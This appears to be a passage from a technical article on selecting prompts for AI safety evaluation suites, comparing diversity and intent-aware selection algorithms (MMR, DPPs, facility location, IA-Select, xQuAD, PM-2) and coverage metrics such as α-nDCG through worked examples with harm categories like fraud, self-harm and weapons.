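| DPP without relevance | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Junk |
| DPP with relevance | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.01 | Weapons |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | Weapons |

Facility location favors the dense parts of the pool. It will pick a weapons prompt once no remaining fraud prompt adds more than 6.2. If the pool had 30 weapons prompts instead of 10, the first would add 18.2 and be picked immediately. The order therefore depends on how many prompts of each harm type the builders happened to collect, just as it would if they weighted each type by its share of the pool.

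Farthest-point selection picks unusual prompts early but can't distinguish a rare harm from junk. In this example, it would select all ten junk items before the first weapons prompt. A minimum relevance score prevents this, and Carbonell and Goldstein's original definition of MMR includes such a threshold. Simple filters also help. VLSafetyBencher, the automated suite builder from Zhu and colleagues, discards text prompts of 24 characters or fewer before selection starts.

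None of the methods gives the weapons cluster much more than one prompt. Once the suite has one, the other nine weapons prompts have a similarity of 0.8 to it and look as repetitive as another fraud prompt, so the failure rate for weapons would be based on only one or two prompts. Random selection also does badly, because a random suite of 100 would have one weapons prompt on average, and about 35% of such suites would have none.

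*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a red-teaming paper, found a similar trade-off on real safety prompts. It compared ten ways of choosing 50 of 278 HarmBench requests, all under the same category constraints. Farthest-point selection did best at representing the least well-represented request, but facility location represented requests better on average. A DPP made the subset more diverse but not more representative. The comparison measured distances between embeddings and did not test whether the 50 requests gave the same failure rates as the full 278.

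### What should count as relevance

In the example, MMR selects the weapons prompt only because its relevance score is high. The past failure rate, meaning the share of earlier models that responded harmfully to the prompt, is a tempting source for that score. These figures are often already available, and a prompt that several models have failed is clearly effective.

Suppose earlier models failed on the fraud prompt 60% of the time, on the weapons prompt 5% of the time and never on the junk item. If these failure rates are used as relevance and λ = 0.5, MMR picks the junk item, which scores −0.05, over the weapons prompt at −0.075 and the fraud prompt at −0.10. A failure rate near zero can mean that a prompt is meaningless or that models reliably refuse a dangerous request, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

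Choosing prompts by past failure rates also concentrates a suite on known weaknesses. If earlier models handled weapons requests well, few such prompts enter the suite, and testers may not notice that a new model is worse at refusing them. Meanwhile, developers have had time to train against the weaknesses that the suite does test.

VLSafetyBencher shows how much this kind of selection can change the measured failure rate. It selects prompts using both disagreement between models and a harmfulness score, which is the average probability, as estimated by three automated judges, that a panel of models responded harmfully. Zhu and colleagues report a mean failure rate of 39.2% on the finished suite, compared with 20.8% without the selection step. The difference reflects the choice of prompts rather than a change in the models' safety.

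Judged validity avoids this problem because a person or a model rates each prompt without seeing any responses to it. The rater asks whether the request is intelligible, whether answering it would cause harm and whether that harm is the intended one. The weapons prompt then scores 0.9 whether or not earlier models refused it. Zhu and colleagues did a related check by hand and found that the image and text interacted as intended in 140 of 150 image-question pairs. Checking the whole pool this way would take more work. Raters can also be wrong about unfamiliar harms, but their mistakes do not automatically favour prompts that defeated earlier models.

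Past failures should not determine which prompts enter a suite meant to estimate how often models fail, but they are still useful for finding as many faults as possible in one model.

### When wording hides the harm

All these methods treat distance between embeddings as a sign that two prompts test different things. General-purpose embeddings reflect subject, style, length and language, and only some of that concerns harm. A blunt request for a phishing email may be far from the same request inside a long story. Two stories with the same opening may be close together even if one leads to fraud and the other to self-harm. A question about how to spot a phishing email may also be close to a question about how to write one, although only the second is a useful test.

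Suppose prompt D is A rewritten as a story, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to A of only 0.30. With λ = 0.5, D scores 0.29 and C scores 0.20. MMR would then choose D, a second version of the same request, over C, which asks about a different crime, and the diversity score would rise.

Evidence from other fields suggests that choosing a diverse set depends heavily on how the items are represented. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) used farthest-point selection and clustering to choose datasets for comparing models. Both methods generally beat random selection when the dataset descriptions captured what drives model rankings. They were much less reliable for recommender systems, where the available descriptions carried little of that information.

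Embeddings can reflect harm more closely if they include more than the prompt. *Coresets Before Score Sets* adds the correct answer or marking instructions to each question before embedding it. Builders of a safety suite could similarly add a sentence describing what a harmful response would help someone do. They could also have a model reduce each prompt to its underlying request, which would place A and D close together again.

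Adding a measure of shared words, which makes up 30% of Nian and colleagues' similarity score, may have the opposite effect when many prompts share a template. Builders can check any of these choices on a few hundred pairs of prompts that people have labeled as testing the same harm or different harms. They can also compare prompts by how models respond to them, as in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which a later section covers.

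### Comparisons with random selection

Random selection requires no extra work and is hard to beat for estimating an average. Every prompt has the same chance of selection, so the expected failure rate of the suite equals that of the pool. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 200 random prompts in a large pool will typically be off by about three percentage points. But *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that builders fix one subset and reuse it for every model, so an unlucky draw affects every later result. The quality of its random subsets varied considerably across ten draws.

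Nian and colleagues tested subset selection in automatic prompt optimisation, where one model proposes instructions and another tries them on a small set of questions. They used mathematics and science questions, in sets of 20 to 262, and measured accuracy with the winning instruction. Accuracy averaged 66.0% with random subsets and 64.6% with plain facility location. Facility location matched random selection on the smaller sets (65.8% against 65.7%) but did worse on the larger ones (63.3% against 66.3%).

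A version that gave more weight to difficult questions averaged 67.1%. Picking the questions where the model's reported confidence was lowest, with no diversity term, gave the best result, 67.6%. Nian and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, so differences of one or two points may be noise. Their goal also differed from a test suite's, because a subset can help improve instructions without reproducing the full set's score.

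The result for DPPs is no more encouraging. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, 2026) predicted whether a model's answer was correct, partly from the model's record on similar questions in a reference set. They used a k-DPP to make the reference set diverse, which gave only a small improvement over uniform random sampling. They kept the k-DPP because they had already computed the embeddings, so it added little work. Neither this experiment nor the one on prompt optimisation tested a safety suite or measured a failure rate.

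The strongest evidence for facility location comes from *Coresets Before Score Sets*, which chose subsets of 70 to 200 prompts from about 61,000 in 35 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks concerned safety. The researchers compared 18 models' scores on each subset with their full scores in five areas, such as coding and mathematics. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the full score.

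| Selection method | Error with 80 prompts | Error with 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Random | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| DPP, best version overall | 26.6% | 15.9% |
| Farthest-point, text embeddings | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| DPP, cosine similarity | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.2% | 68.4% |

The last row is further evidence against using past failures to measure relevance. Facility location's lead may partly come from the main version treating prompts from different benchmarks as having no similarity, which stopped it from concentrating on one benchmark. Random selection can achieve a similar spread by drawing equally from each benchmark. Even without this constraint, though, facility location beat random selection.

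*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reached a less favourable result with the same method. It kept 20% of the prompts in each of six benchmarks and compared four methods that use only the prompts, including facility location. Their errors were often substantially higher than those of random selection. The two results may be compatible, because 80 prompts from 35 very different benchmarks leave large gaps that careful selection can reduce, while a random fifth of a single benchmark probably covers it well already.

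Other studies find that selection helps most when the subset is very small. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose whole benchmarks to predict a leaderboard's remaining scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 with one benchmark but by only 0.023 with five, a difference that was not statistically significant. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a subset to rank the models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the required gap was 20 percentage points for random selection and 12.5 for a method based on earlier models' answers. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both.

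Removing close neighbours does not seem to improve accuracy either. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) tested this at several similarity thresholds, and random subsets of the same size had slightly lower errors at every threshold. It recommends random sampling for unbiased score estimates, and its own method for producing a single reproducible subset.

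*SPEED-Bench* (2026) is a counterexample. It tests speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. Optimising for diversity made the ranking of subject categories far more consistent between repeated selections than random sampling did, with about 14 times less disagreement in one setting. Some of that consistency may arise because an optimiser tends to return similar subsets each time, and similar subsets can all give the same wrong ranking.

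In most of these comparisons, a subset does well if it reproduces the full set's scores. That is a doubtful goal for a safety suite if 98% of the pool concerns fraud, because the pool's overall failure rate would barely depend on how models respond to weapons prompts. A better test would hide trusted harm labels from the selection methods, run several models on the whole pool and compare how accurately each method's subset estimates the failure rate for each harm type. None of these studies ran such a test. Without those results, random selection from a pool cleared of near-duplicates and invalid prompts is a sensible default for estimating an overall rate. MMR with judged validity has a better chance of including rare harms if the embeddings separate them from the rest of the pool.

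## Choosing prompts so that every harm type is served

MMR and the other similarity-based methods select only about one prompt from a small cluster of weapons prompts, because they use no information about harm types. If every prompt in the candidate pool has a harm label and every harm type has a weight, a method can track how well the suite covers each type. Three well-known search algorithms, IA-Select, xQuAD and PM-2, do this with a list of intents instead of harm types. All three add one item at a time. They differ in how quickly a type's priority falls as the suite gains prompts of that type, which determines when they add a prompt for a rare harm.

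### IA-Select

Agrawal and colleagues designed IA-Select to maximise the chance that the average searcher finds at least one useful result. For a test suite, let w(c) be the weight of harm type c, and let V(d, c) be the probability that prompt d satisfies type c. The quantity to maximise is

Σ (over every type c) of w(c) × [1 − Π (over every chosen prompt d) of (1 − V(d, c))].

The product is the chance that none of the chosen prompts satisfies the harm type, assuming that the prompts succeed or fail independently. A search result satisfies an intent if the searcher finds it useful. The nearest equivalent is that a prompt satisfies a harm type if it is an adequate test of that harm on its own, whether or not a model fails it.

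The algorithm gives each type a remaining need, U(c), which starts at the type's weight. Each step has three parts:

1. Score every remaining prompt as the sum of U(c) × V(d, c) over the types it tests.
2. Add the prompt with the highest score.
3. Multiply U(c) by 1 − V(d, c) for each type that the new prompt tests.

A prompt with V = 0.5 halves the remaining need for prompts of its harm type. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best possible set of any given size when each item serves only one type.

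A harm type's share of the places can differ from its weight. In an example from the same paper, one category has a weight of 0.7 but only one good document, and another has a weight of 0.3 and three fairly good ones. IA-Select gives the second category three of the first five places.

IA-Select never compares two prompts directly, so if two fraud prompts have the same V, it scores them equally, even if one rewords a prompt already in the suite. Builders need to remove near-duplicates first or use a method such as MMR to choose within each type.

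### xQuAD

Santos and colleagues combine a similar calculation with the document's relevance to the query as a whole. xQuAD's score is

(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × Σ (over every type c) of w(c) × V(d, c) × Π (over every chosen prompt j) of (1 − V(j, c)).

The part after λ is IA-Select's score, and the update after each pick is also the same. The aim is a list that is relevant overall and also serves intents that earlier results have missed. A higher λ means more diversity here, whereas in MMR it means less. At λ = 1 the relevance part disappears, leaving only IA-Select's score, as *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research* (Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues, 2017) also notes.

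For a suite, the relevance part could be a rating of how valid each prompt is as a test, but this can keep a rare harm out of the suite. Santos and colleagues found that λ of about 0.15 worked best for two of their three starting rankings. At that setting, a prompt with V = 0.5 for a type of weight 0.001 gets at most 0.15 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000075 from the diversity part. If every fraud prompt has a relevance 0.0001 higher than that prompt's, each gets an extra 0.85 × 0.0001 = 0.000085 from the relevance part. xQuAD would then pick every fraud prompt before the rare one.

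Tuning λ is also harder for a test suite than for a search engine. Santos and colleagues tuned it on some queries and tested it on others, using human judgements of which pages served which subtopics. A suite builder usually has one evaluation to design and no earlier suites with known right answers to tune on, so it is safer to admit only valid prompts and set λ to 1.

### PM-2

Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, took their method from elections. New Zealand uses the Sainte-Laguë method to allocate seats in parliament, and PM-2 applies it to search results. In a test suite, the harm types are the parties, their weights are the votes and the places are the seats. Before each pick, PM-2 calculates a quotient for every type:

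weight ÷ (2 × seats held + 1).

The type with the highest quotient has first claim on the next place. PM-2 then adds the prompt with the highest value of

λ × (that type's quotient) × V + (1 − λ) × Σ (over the other types) of quotient × V.

The second part favours prompts that also test other types. After picking a prompt, the method divides the seat among the harm types in proportion to the prompt's V for each. A prompt that tests only fraud fills a whole fraud seat, and one that tests fraud and self-harm equally fills half a seat for each.

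PM-2 is designed to produce a list that represents topics in proportion to their popularity. If 90% of the pages for "java" concern the programming language and 10% the island, Dang and Croft prefer a list with nine pages on the language and one on the island to a list with five of each. This is close to the proportional scheme that Agrawal and colleagues reject. Dang and Croft define popularity as a topic's share of the retrieved documents. In a test suite, this would be a harm type's share of the candidate prompts, so a builder should instead choose a weight for each harm type.

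### When a rare harm first gets in

Suppose fraud has a weight of 0.6, self-harm 0.399 and biological weapons 0.001. Each prompt tests one type and has V = 0.5, and the pool has plenty of prompts for all three.

Because V is the same throughout, IA-Select always picks from the type with the greatest remaining need. It starts with fraud, whose need falls from 0.6 to 0.3, then picks self-harm, whose need falls from 0.399 to 0.1995. It keeps alternating between the two. After ten fraud prompts and nine self-harm prompts, the remaining need is 0.6 ÷ 1,024 = 0.00059 for fraud and 0.399 ÷ 512 = 0.00078 for self-harm. Both are below the 0.001 for weapons, so the 20th prompt is the first weapons prompt.

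In PM-2, the quotient for weapons also stays at 0.001 until the type has a seat. Fraud drops below that after 300 prompts (0.6 ÷ 601 = 0.000998). After 199 self-harm prompts, the quotient for self-harm is 0.399 ÷ 399, which is exactly 0.001. Weapons and self-harm therefore tie for place 500, and weapons gets either that place or the next. (This assumes a λ above 0.5. V has no effect because it is the same for every prompt.)

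The gap is so large because IA-Select halves a harm type's weight each time it picks a prompt of that type, while PM-2 divides the original weight by 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Fraud starts with 600 times the weight of weapons. Ten halvings cancel that advantage, since 2^10 is 1,024, but the PM-2 divisor passes 600 only after 300 picks. IA-Select aims for at least one adequate test of each type. After ten fraud prompts with V = 0.5, the chance of having one is 99.9%, so more fraud prompts add very little. PM-2 aims to give each type its proportional share, which for fraud is 300 prompts out of 500. Weapons gets its first prompt when its own share reaches half a prompt (500 × 0.001 = 0.5).

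After place 20, IA-Select gives every third place to a weapons prompt. The weights give fraud and self-harm a head start of nine or ten prompts, but then all three types grow at the same rate. A suite of 200 would have 70 prompts on fraud, 69 on self-harm and 61 on weapons, while PM-2 would choose 120 on fraud, 80 on self-harm and none on weapons. Few search engine designers would notice this, because they care about the first ten or twenty results. By place 20, the quantity that IA-Select maximises has reached 99.8% of its limit, so the order of later picks depends on tiny differences that are correct only if V is exactly right.

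IA-Select is also less sensitive than PM-2 to changes in the weights. If the evaluator doubles the weight of weapons to 0.002 and takes the extra 0.001 from self-harm, the first weapons prompt moves from 20th to 18th place in IA-Select, but from 500th to 250th in PM-2. This is a considerable advantage because people can easily disagree about the weight of a rare catastrophe by a factor of ten or more.

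IA-Select is much more sensitive to V, as the next table shows. The table uses the original weights and the same V for all prompts.

| Chance that one prompt satisfies its type (V) | IA-Select's first weapons prompt | PM-2's first weapons prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | place 7 | place 500 |
| 0.5 | place 20 | place 500 |
| 0.2 | place 57 | place 500 |
| 0.1 | place 119 | place 500 |
| 0.05 | place 243 | place 500 |
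| 0.01 | place 1,234 | place 500 |

When V is high, IA-Select treats one prompt as nearly enough to test a harm type, so it moves on from fraud quickly. When V is low, it keeps adding fraud prompts, and below a V of about 0.025 it reaches weapons later than PM-2 does. Measuring a failure rate takes many prompts, which argues for a low V, but a low V delays the rare harms that the method was supposed to cover. A builder who chooses a low V therefore needs a separate guarantee that rare types are included.

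### Prompts that test two types

Some prompts test more than one harm. In the content moderation benchmark *GMP* (2026), 81% of the unsafe samples have two or more violation labels. Its builders deliberately chose overlapping cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often violations overlap in ordinary content.

Suppose the pool also has a prompt that tests both fraud and weapons, with V = 0.5 for each. IA-Select scores it at (0.6 + 0.001) × 0.5 = 0.3005, just above the 0.3 for a pure fraud prompt, and picks it first. This puts weapons, the rare type, in the suite at place 1, but it also reduces the remaining need for weapons to 0.0005, which delays the first weapons-only prompt from place 20 to 22.

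If the pool has an unlimited supply of prompts that combine fraud and weapons, IA-Select uses one every time it serves fraud. The remaining needs for both harms then fall in proportion, with weapons always at one six-hundredth of fraud, so IA-Select never picks a prompt about weapons alone. That would be a serious gap, because when a model refuses a combined prompt, the evaluator can't tell which harm caused the refusal. A model that refuses only fraud would look as safe on weapons as one that refuses both.

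PM-2 has a different problem because each combined prompt fills only half a fraud seat, so fraud needs twice as many prompts to reach its share. With λ = 0.7, a suite of 200 would have 150 combined prompts and 50 self-harm prompts, compared with 120 fraud and 80 self-harm prompts before. Weapons would get 75 seats, although its proportional share is 0.2 of a seat.

With combined prompts, IA-Select is also no longer guaranteed to find the best set. Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted types. One document has V = 0.8 for both types, and two others each have V = 1 for a different type. IA-Select picks the document that serves both types first and reaches a total of 0.9 after its second pick, whereas the two specialised documents together would score 1. IA-Select still has the same 63% guarantee as facility location because its total is also submodular.

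A simple safeguard is to require a minimum number of prompts that test each harm type alone, and to consider prompts that combine harm types only for the remaining places.

### Quotas and the worst-served type

A quota fixes the number of prompts for each type in advance and needs neither V nor λ. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, has 10 prompts for each of 44 categories. It first sorted ten earlier datasets into those categories and found far too many prompts in some, such as fraud and system intrusion, and far too few on self-harm and privacy violations. Many categories had too few usable prompts for a balanced suite, so new ones were written. An unfilled quota makes such a shortage obvious, whereas IA-Select would select prompts of other types without reporting it.

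Proportional quotas serve rare harms less well. *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (Capannini, Perego and colleagues, 2011) introduced OptSelect, which guarantees each intent its proportional number of results, rounded down. A harm type with a weight of 0.001 is therefore guaranteed no prompts until the suite has 1,000. OptSelect's main advantage is speed, which matters little to someone who builds a suite once. It chose 1,000 results from 100,000 in 14 milliseconds, compared with about 2.8 seconds for xQuAD and 4.1 for IA-Select.

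*Search Result Diversification with Guarantee of Topic Proportionality* (Sarwar, Addanki and colleagues, 2020) criticises PM-2 because it may leave out less popular topics. The paper's alternative requires at least one document for every topic, as well as a roughly proportional number. Using this selection before PM-2 improved α-NDCG by 3.2% over PM-2 alone. A test suite can set a higher minimum than one prompt per harm type. In the last row of the next table, each type has 30 reserved places, a number chosen only for illustration, and PM-2 distributes the other 110.

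| Method, for a suite of 200 | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-Select, V = 0.5 | 70 | 69 | 61 |
| PM-2 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Proportional quotas, rounded down (one place left over) | 120 | 79 | 0 |
| Equal quotas | 67 | 67 | 66 |
| 30 for each type, the rest by PM-2 | 96 | 74 | 30 |

Quotas balance a prompt set only on the attributes they apply to. *SoSBench* (2025), which tests for dangerous scientific help, has 500 prompts for each of six scientific domains, but its risk categories are still uneven across domains. A smaller version has 50 prompts drawn at random from each domain. Results on these 300 prompts had a correlation of 0.997 with results on all 3,000, so random selection within quotas can work very well when the pool is already balanced and clean.

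Another approach is to make the worst-served type as well served as possible. If all prompts are equally good and test one type each, this gives every type an equal quota, and each type has a prompt within the first three places. The approach ignores the weights, which suits an evaluator who considers a gap in any type unacceptable.

The problem is much harder with combined prompts. Krause, McMahan and colleagues give an example in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* that is easy to adapt to prompts. Suppose a suite has room for two prompts and must cover two harms. The pool has one excellent prompt for each harm and two vague prompts that test both harms slightly. Adding an excellent prompt first leaves the other harm untested, so the score of the worst-served type stays at zero. Adding a vague prompt raises that score a little. A greedy method therefore picks both vague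 prompts, although the two excellent ones would be far better.

No efficient method can avoid this in every case. Krause and colleagues prove that, unless a large class of apparently hard problems is actually easy, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best worst-case score with a fixed number of items. Their algorithm, SATURATE, gets around this limit by allowing a somewhat larger set. It sets a target score and caps each type's score there, so improving a type beyond the target adds nothing. It then adds items greedily to raise the average capped score until every type reaches the target. If this takes too many items, it lowers the target; otherwise it raises it. The final set's worst-case score is at least as good as that of the best set of the planned size, but the set may need more items, by a factor that grows slowly (logarithmically) with the scores involved.

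Krause and colleagues tested SATURATE on choosing where to place rainfall sensors among 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest, without allowing it extra sensors. It did far better than the greedy method on the worst-measured location, and its average accuracy was comparable to that of a method that optimised the average.

Protecting the worst-served type can still take up most of the suite. If weapons prompts have V = 0.1 and the others have V = 0.5, it takes between six and seven weapons prompts to match one fraud prompt. A suite of 200 would then have about 153 weapons prompts and 23 or 24 for each of the other types. If the pool has no valid prompt for some type, the worst score is zero for every possible suite, so it can't be used to choose between them. The builder has to report that type as untested and leave it out of the calculation.

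For most suites, the best compromise seems to be a minimum number of prompts for each harm type, plus a rule for filling the remaining places. This approach is easy to explain, it keeps rare harms in the suite regardless of their weight, and readers can check it by counting the prompts of each type.

### How the algorithms did in search

Agrawal and colleagues ran three experiments, in which IA-Select reranked the top 50 results from a commercial search engine. In the first, on about 900 queries with at least two categories each, IA-Select scored higher than three commercial engines on measures that weight each category by its probability. But the algorithm and the measures used the same probabilities, so the researchers advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

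The second experiment took its scoring probabilities from people instead. For each of 200 queries, seven paid workers chose the meaning they had in mind from three options and rated the results for that meaning. IA-Select scored 0.869 on the first five results, and the search engine scored 0.860. The third experiment combined these probabilities with the relevance judgements from the first experiment, and IA-Select again beat all three engines. The workers saw only the three most likely categories for each query, so the second and third experiments excluded rarer meanings.

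Santos and colleagues tested different lists of intents and also compared xQuAD with MMR and a simulated version of IA-Select on the same TREC 2009 queries. Each method reranked the top 1,000 pages from three standard ranking formulas, and xQuAD and IA-Select used the official subtopics. The table gives α-NDCG for the first ten results.

| Method | BM25 | DPH | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ranking | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.096 |
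| MMR | 0.150 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| IA-Select | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.086 |
| xQuAD | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.104 |

IA-Select made every ranking worse here, but the inputs may be more responsible than the algorithm. Capannini and colleagues used the same queries and the DPH formula with different estimates of how well each page served each intent. At their best settings, IA-Select raised the score from 0.212 to 0.215, and xQuAD raised it to 0.242. IA-Select depends entirely on such estimates, whereas xQuAD can fall back on the original relevance score when they are poor.

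Dang and Croft tested PM-2 on 98 TREC queries. With the official subtopics, its α-NDCG for the first 20 results was 0.347 on the 2009 queries and 0.455 on the 2010 queries, compared with 0.330 and 0.407 for xQuAD. Only the 2010 difference was statistically significant.

Diversification improves weak starting rankings more often than strong ones. Akcay and colleagues applied IA-Select and xQuAD to 71 rankings that teams had submitted to TREC between 2009 and 2011. IA-Select significantly improved 18 of the 19 weakest rankings but only 3 of the 10 strongest, while xQuAD improved 17 and 3. Tuning λ separately for each ranking could double the share of strong rankings that improved significantly. By analogy, these algorithms may add little to a candidate pool that is already carefully balanced.

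These experiments show that a list of intents can help a search engine serve several meanings within ten or twenty results, but they are weak evidence about safety suites. Both Santos and colleagues and Dang and Croft weighted all subtopics equally, so neither team tested what happens to a subtopic with a weight of 0.001. PM-2 therefore succeeded by sharing places equally among subtopics, which does not support giving a rare harm a tiny share. None of the experiments estimated a failure rate.

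### Mislabelled prompts

All these methods rely on harm labels, which often come from a language model. Labelling errors distort results most for rare types. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts has 6,000 on fraud, 3,990 on self-harm and 10 on biological weapons. A classifier correctly labels nine of the ten weapons prompts, but also labels 1% of the others, about 100 prompts, as weapons. Only 8% of the 109 prompts with that label are correctly labelled. If IA-Select chose 61 of them for a suite of 200, about five would be about weapons, so the reported failure rate for weapons would mostly measure failures on fraud and self-harm prompts.

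Agrawal and colleagues allow for uncertain labels by multiplying a document's quality by the probability that it belongs to the category. Here, V for weapons would fall from 0.5 to about 0.04. IA-Select would then pick its first prompt labeled as weapons at place 27 instead of 20, and would pick many more afterwards, because each one reduces the remaining need by only 4%. This is reasonable when labels are doubtful, but it is better to have someone read all 109 prompts, which would take a few hours at most. Finding the weapons prompt the classifier missed is harder, because it is among thousands of others. Builders can start with the prompts most similar to the nine confirmed ones.

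Some labelling errors occur because the listed harm types are too similar. According to *GMP*, the two most similar categories in SORRY-Bench are system intrusion and malware, which share technical vocabulary and can describe steps in the same attack. If a classifier often confuses two such categories, the errors affect the one with fewer prompts more.

A classifier also needs an option for prompts that fit no harm category, or it will give every harmless prompt a harm label. For *STAR-1* (2025), a safety training set, a language model sorted about 41,000 supposedly harmful instructions into eight categories or "Other". The dataset needed "Other" mainly because the collection included harmless instructions and borderline ones that even people might struggle to judge.

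Search diversification methods similarly depend on accurate labels. Dang and Croft grouped their queries by how closely the relevance estimates for each subtopic matched human judgements. PM-2 raised α-NDCG by 0.155 for the queries with the most accurate estimates and by 0.029 for those with the least accurate. The gains for xQuAD were 0.086 and 0.020.

PM-2 is particularly vulnerable when a type has no good candidates, because it still reserves places for that type and fills them with irrelevant items. When the starting results covered fewer than half of a query's subtopics, PM-2 lowered the score for 36% of queries and raised it for 28%. When they covered at least three quarters, it raised the score for 75% and lowered it for 22%. Suite builders should therefore confirm that the pool has enough valid prompts for each type before running any of these algorithms.

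## Scoring how well a suite covers the harm types

After choosing a suite, a builder still has to show other people how well it covers the list of harm types. Search researchers have several metrics for this. These use the harm type of each prompt and, in some cases, harm weights and a rating of how well each prompt tests its type. They don't require any model's responses, unlike the measures covered in a later section. They differ mainly in how much credit they give for further prompts on the same type and how far the score falls when a type is missing.

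### Subtopic recall

Zhai and colleagues defined subtopic recall as the share of a topic's subtopics that appear in at least one of the first K results. For a test suite, K is the number of prompts, and the formula becomes

subtopic recall = (harm types with at least one prompt) ÷ (harm types on the list).

Recall is the unweighted form of coverage. It is easy to explain, and it falls whenever a harm type is missing. But one prompt is enough to count a type as covered, so a suite with one weapons prompt gets the same credit for that type as a suite with fifty. A stricter version counts a type only if it has at least m prompts, where m depends on how precisely the evaluator wants to estimate each type's failure rate.

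Zhai and colleagues also defined subtopic precision, the smallest number of documents that could reach a given recall divided by the number the search engine needed. This is less useful for a suite, because a value of 0.2 means the suite has five times as many prompts as coverage requires, and those extra prompts may be necessary to measure failure rates reliably.

### α-nDCG

Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, proposed a metric that gives some credit for returning to a subtopic, but less each time. The credit for the item at place k is

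gain(k) = Σ (over every type c) of J(k, c) × (1 − α)^r(c, k).

J(k, c) is 1 if an assessor judged that item k covers type c, and 0 otherwise. The exponent r(c, k) is the number of earlier items that cover type c. With α = 0.5, the first item that covers a type scores 1 for that type, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. With α = 0, every repeat gets full credit, and with α = 1, only the first item for each type gets any credit.

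The metric then reduces the credit for later places and adds it up:

α-DCG = Σ (over every place k) of gain(k) ÷ log2(k + 1).

Dividing this by the total for the best possible list gives α-nDCG (the "n" stands for "normalised"). In an example from the same paper, a search for a cruise line returns one article that answers two of the assessors' questions, then two that each repeat an answer. The gains are 2, 1/2 and 1/4, and the discounted total is 2.44. The best possible list would start with gains of 2, 2 and 1, for a discounted total of 3.76, so α-nDCG for the first three results is 0.65.

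Clarke and colleagues define α as the probability that a positive judgement is correct. If labels are doubtful, a second item on the same subtopic deserves more credit, because the first may not have covered it. They suggest α = 0.36 for an automatic labelling method whose matches were right 36% of the time. Others simply pick a value. For example, *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 throughout.

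### When to keep the rank discount

An evaluator who runs the whole suite should drop the logarithm, because the order of the prompts makes no difference. Clarke and colleagues treat the discount as optional, so this doesn't require a new metric. Without it, the total depends only on n(c), the number of prompts on each type. With harm weights w(c) added, it is

score = Σ (over every type c) of w(c) × [1 − (1 − α)^n(c)] ÷ α.

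The discount is worth keeping if the evaluator runs prompts in order and may have to stop early. Suppose a suite has four fraud prompts, three on self-harm and three on biological weapons, with equal weights and α = 0.5. One order alternates between the types, and another runs all the fraud prompts, then self-harm, then weapons. Both orders score 100% without the discount, but the grouped order scores 90% with it. If the evaluator stops after five prompts, the alternating order will have covered all three types, while the grouped order will have covered fraud four times, self-harm once and weapons not at all.

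However, the logarithm was meant to reflect the effort of reading down a results page, and a testing budget works differently. At place 200 it leaves only 13% of the credit, even if the run is certain to get that far. It makes more sense to multiply each gain by the probability that the run reaches that place. If the run has an even chance of stopping after five of the ten prompts, the multiplier is 1 for the first five places and 0.5 for the other five, and the grouped order scores 88%.

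### Two suites of ten prompts

Suppose suite A has eight prompts on fraud, two on self-harm and none on weapons, while suite B has four, three and three. Each prompt tests one harm type, and α is 0.5. The evaluator will run every prompt, so the score does not discount prompts that come later in the suite.

Eight fraud prompts score 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, for a total of 1.992. Two self-harm prompts score 1.5. In suite B, the group of four prompts scores 1.875 and each group of three scores 1.75. The best suite of ten depends on the weights. With equal weights, it has four, three and three prompts, like suite B. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it has five, three and two prompts respectively (or four, four and two, which scores the same).

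| Weights for fraud, self-harm, weapons | Suite A | Suite B | Best possible | A as a share of best | B as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.164 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.645 | 1.825 | 1.838 | 90% | 99% |

Suite A's subtopic recall is two thirds with either set of weights. Its weighted score is 90%, even though it has no weapons prompts and so can't detect a model that gives detailed help with biological weapons. Weapons prompts contribute only 8% of the best possible total, so leaving them out lowers the score only slightly, and the extra fraud prompts make up part of the loss.

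A smaller α makes this worse. An evaluator might reasonably choose α = 0.1 because measuring a failure rate takes many prompts, so repeats should keep most of their value. With the unequal weights, suite A is then the best possible ten-prompt suite and scores 100%, while suite B, which tests all three harms, scores 79%. The best possible suite would have no weapons prompt until it had 30 prompts in total.

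Weighted subtopic recall, which adds up the weights of the covered types, has the same weakness and gives suite A 90%. Zhao and colleagues use this measure and a weighted α-nDCG to score search results on complex questions. The weakness matters less there because their experts rate each subtopic's importance from 1 to 5, so no subtopic can have less than a fifth of another's weight. The experts also agreed fairly well on the ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.742, where 1 is perfect agreement). Harm weights based on frequency can differ by a factor of several hundred, and people disagree about them far more.

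### Intent-aware metrics and ERR-IA

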